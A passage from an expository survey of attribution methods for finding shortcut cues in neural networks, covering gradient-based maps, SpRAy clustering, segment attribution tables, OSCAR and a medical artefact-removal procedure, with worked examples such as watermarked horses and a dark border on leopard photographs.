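| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

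The gradient was nearly perfect for BERT but found only about half of the two-word cues for the LSTM. Gradient times input showed the opposite pattern. LIME performed most evenly across the two networks.

A map with a precision of 0.5 may still be correct. If the network reads only the first word of an ordered pair, it still classifies every test text correctly, and the map should highlight only that word. Bastings and colleagues made this shortcut less likely by inserting single cue words into ordinary texts without changing the texts' labels. Other methods scored higher on the same LSTM, which also suggests that it used both words.

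Small choices in how to compute a score mattered as much as the choice of method. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, so the gradient for a word is also a list, and software has to reduce it to one score. On BERT, using the list's length as a vector gave a precision of 0.99 for the one-word cue, while averaging its entries gave about 0.4. The choice of baseline made a similar difference for Integrated Gradients. These results come from a single training run per setting, but the gaps are large.

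Attribution can therefore work very well when the units are meaningful and the method suits the network. However, the experiment tested only texts that contained the cue, and someone with a new kind of network wouldn't know in advance which method suits it.

### Reading many maps at once

People usually look at maps one at a time, so they can easily miss a cue that appears in only a few images. A program can search thousands of maps for recurring patterns without anyone specifying the cue in advance, which is the best argument for using maps to find unknown cues.

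Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, did this by clustering LRP maps. Their method, SpRAy, first shrinks the maps to a common size and measures how similar each is to the others. If $W$ is the matrix of these similarities and $D$ is the diagonal matrix of its row sums, the method examines the eigenvalues of

$$\mathcal{L} = D - W$$

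The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups with no similarity between them, and eigenvalues close to zero indicate groups that are nearly separate. A person then looks at a few maps from each group. For horse photographs in the PASCAL VOC collection, this revealed a strategy of relying on a watermark. About 20 per cent of the horse photographs in the training set carry the watermark (Hinns and Martens, 2025, *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*).

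Hinns and Martens point out that this kind of clustering depends on position. If the watermark could appear in any of the four corners, its maps would probably form four small groups instead of one large one. A blur over the whole background might not form a group.

Their own method, the segment attribution table, therefore groups pixels by what they show. A segmentation model finds named parts of each image, such as "eyes" or "mane". For a part with mask $m$ and a map with scores $M_i$, the table records

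$$\bar{a} = \left|\frac{\sum_i m_i M_i}{\sum_i m_i}\right|$$

and ranks the parts by this value. Averaging the ranks over many images shows which parts the network generally relies on.

To test the tables, Hinns and Martens trained networks to distinguish horses from zebras, with a watermark in a random corner of some of the zebra pictures. They varied the share of training zebras with a watermark and computed the tables on a test set where every zebra had one. The watermark clearly stood out in the tables once the share reached about 15 per cent. At 25 per cent, its average rank among the 12 parts was about 2.3, close to the 1.5 it eventually reached, but adding it to the test pictures changed accuracy by only 3.6 per cent. The change was 50 per cent for networks that relied on the watermark completely.

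Because the test pictures stayed the same, the change in rank must have come from the networks. This is encouraging after Clark and colleagues' finding that maps highlighted a watermark whether or not it mattered. But the accuracy comparison was not a sensitive test of reliance, because it seems to have used watermarks only on zebras, most of which the network already recognised, so accuracy could change little. Measuring the spurious score would have involved adding watermarks to horses and counting how many the network then classified as zebras, which might have revealed the shortcut just as early.

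The test also assumed that the cue was known, because Hinns and Martens added "watermark" to the list of parts by hand. A segmentation model can propose parts without a list, but it may miss the cue or give it an unhelpful name. In a second experiment, they used photographs of actions that mostly took place in typical surroundings, such as climbing on rock walls. They made one table for each of three actions on each of two networks, and the person ranked first in only one of the six. The network trained on more varied surroundings gave the person more weight.

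### Comparing three networks

Some cues have no name or visible outline. A network can tell a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, for example, and may use it as a shortcut to a diagnosis. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) propose OSCAR, a method for such cases. It compares the network under inspection with one that predicts the suspected attribute, such as sex, and with a reference network that learned the same diagnosis from balanced data.

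For each network, OSCAR divides the attribution maps into regions, ranks the regions in each image by average score, and takes the median rank of each region over all images. It then asks whether the inspected network $A$ and the attribute network $B$ rank the regions alike in ways that the reference network $C$ doesn't explain. With $r$ for the correlation between two rankings, the answer is the partial correlation

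$$r_{AB \cdot C} = \frac{r_{AB} - r_{AC}\, r_{BC}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{AC}^2)(1 - r_{BC}^2)}}$$

If $r_{AB} = 0.8$, $r_{AC} = 0.6$ and $r_{BC} = 0.5$, the partial correlation is 0.72, so most of the agreement remains after controlling for the reference network.

Achara and colleagues tested the method on faces (hair colour and gender), chest X-rays (fluid around the lungs and sex) and brain scans (Alzheimer's disease and sex). In the face and X-ray data, only 50 of the 10,000 training images were exceptions to the link between the label and the attribute. The partial correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97 across the three tasks. As the researchers added exceptions, the correlation fell to about zero for the X-rays and below zero for the faces. But a simple classifier could predict the patient's sex from the inner features of the balanced X-ray network (AUC 0.91) almost as well as from those of the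 biased one (0.92). The partial correlation is therefore closer to a measure of how much a network relies on the attribute than of whether its features contain that information.

The significance tests probably produce too many false positives. They shuffle the regions as though each were independent, but the main experiments used Grad-CAM's coarse maps, in which neighbouring regions have similar scores. Two smooth maps can resemble each other by chance more often than shuffled maps do.

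The user has to suspect the attribute and have labels for it, but doesn't need to know where the cue is or what it looks like. The images also have to line up, so that a region shows the same body part in every image. With the labels alone, a user can detect the shortcut by comparing accuracy between groups, as Achara and colleagues do. OSCAR also shows where the shortcut lies, and in their tests, toning down those regions improved accuracy for the worst-off group.

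### From finding a cue to removing it

Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, combine several of these ideas in a procedure for medical networks:

1. A program looks for unusual groups of explanations or unusual patterns in the network's activations.
2. An expert examines example images and decides whether a group reflects medicine or an artefact, such as a ruler or a plaster beside a mole.
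3. The program computes a concept vector $v$ from the few images with the artefact, and gives every other image the score $v^\top h(x)$.
4. The expert checks the images with the highest scores, corrects the labels, and the program computes a better vector.
5. An attribution method maps the score back onto the pixels to show where the artefact is.
6. The developers use the labels and locations to make the network unlearn the artefact, then test it again.

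The third step has the same problem as the pixel maps. A linear classifier trained to separate two groups of images can give weight to distractors that only help cancel noise, like the empty corner in the X-ray example. Pahde and colleagues therefore recommend estimating how the activations change when the artefact is present, rather than how best to separate the groups.

They applied the procedure to images of skin, the digestive tract and the chest, and to heart recordings (ECGs), with both planted and naturally occurring artefacts. They report that it found the shortcuts and reduced reliance on them in two convolutional architectures and in vision transformers. A concept vector can also represent a slight shift in colour or brightness, which no mask can outline. The expert is still essential, because automatic methods don't guarantee that any group or direction will match the artefact,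 and someone has to recognise a match when there is one.

### The dark border on the leopards

A case from 2026 shows maps exposing a cue that nobody had planted or suspected. Tongloy and Jomtarak (2026), in *Seeing Why*, built image classifiers for quantum computers and optical devices. These classifiers are simple enough to have exact maps. If $a$ is the list of encoded pixel values, the probability $P_c$ of a class exceeds the share $b_c$ that an uninformative image would get by

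$$P_c - b_c = \sum_i a_i\,(M_c a)_i$$

where the matrix $M_c$ describes the classifier and includes a scaling factor. Each term of the sum is the contribution of one encoded value. For this type of formula, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero and the Shapley value give the same answer, although they disagree for many other models.

In the maps for "leopard", the evidence ran along the top edge of the picture. The researchers found that the leopard photographs had a dark top row, with an average brightness of 50 compared with 88 in the row below. In the median leopard picture, 89 per cent of the net evidence lay in a border two pixels wide that covers 23 per cent of the area.

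They then blanked the border. Accuracy on leopards dropped to 10 per cent, and overall accuracy fell from 62 to 47 per cent. At least six points of the overall drop came from other classes, because leopards made up a tenth of the test pictures and even a fall from 100 to 10 per cent would have lowered overall accuracy by only nine points. Either those classes also had useful evidence near the edge, or blanking made the pictures look strange. When Tongloy and Jomtarak trimmed all the pictures and retrained the network, the border's share of the leopard evidence fell to 17 per cent.

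They found the border in maps of test pictures and chose the trim after seeing those pictures, so they describe their later accuracy figures as exploratory. The discovery is still valid because the training pictures have the same dark row. The maps were probably helpful here because the border was in the same place across many pictures. The maps' exactness may have mattered less, because other methods ranked the pixels about equally well in a deletion test. The classifier was also far simpler than the networks used in hospitals, and a small convolutional network was considerably more accurate on the trimmed pictures.

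### What the user still has to know

The watermark on the horses and the border on the leopards show that maps can reveal a cue nobody has named, provided that it recurs in the images people examine. Single cases can't show how often this works, because people rarely publish the cues they failed to find. The other methods also differ in what they ask of the user:

| Method | What the user needs in advance | Does it need images with the cue? |
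|---|---|---|
| TCAV | The cue itself, as a concept to test | Yes, as examples |
| Automatic concept discovery | The ability to recognise the cue in a group of segments | Yes |
| Influence functions | The training images | Yes, and in the tests the test image had to contain it too |
| Feature synthesis | A class to investigate, and the ability to recognise the cue in artificial pictures | No |
| Clustering of maps | The ability to recognise the cue in a group of maps | Yes, preferably in the same position |
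| Segment attribution tables | A name for the cue, unless the segmentation model supplies one | Yes |
| OSCAR | Labels for the suspected attribute, and a balanced training set | Yes, and the images must line up |
| The procedure of Pahde and colleagues | An expert who can tell an artefact from a medical sign | Yes |
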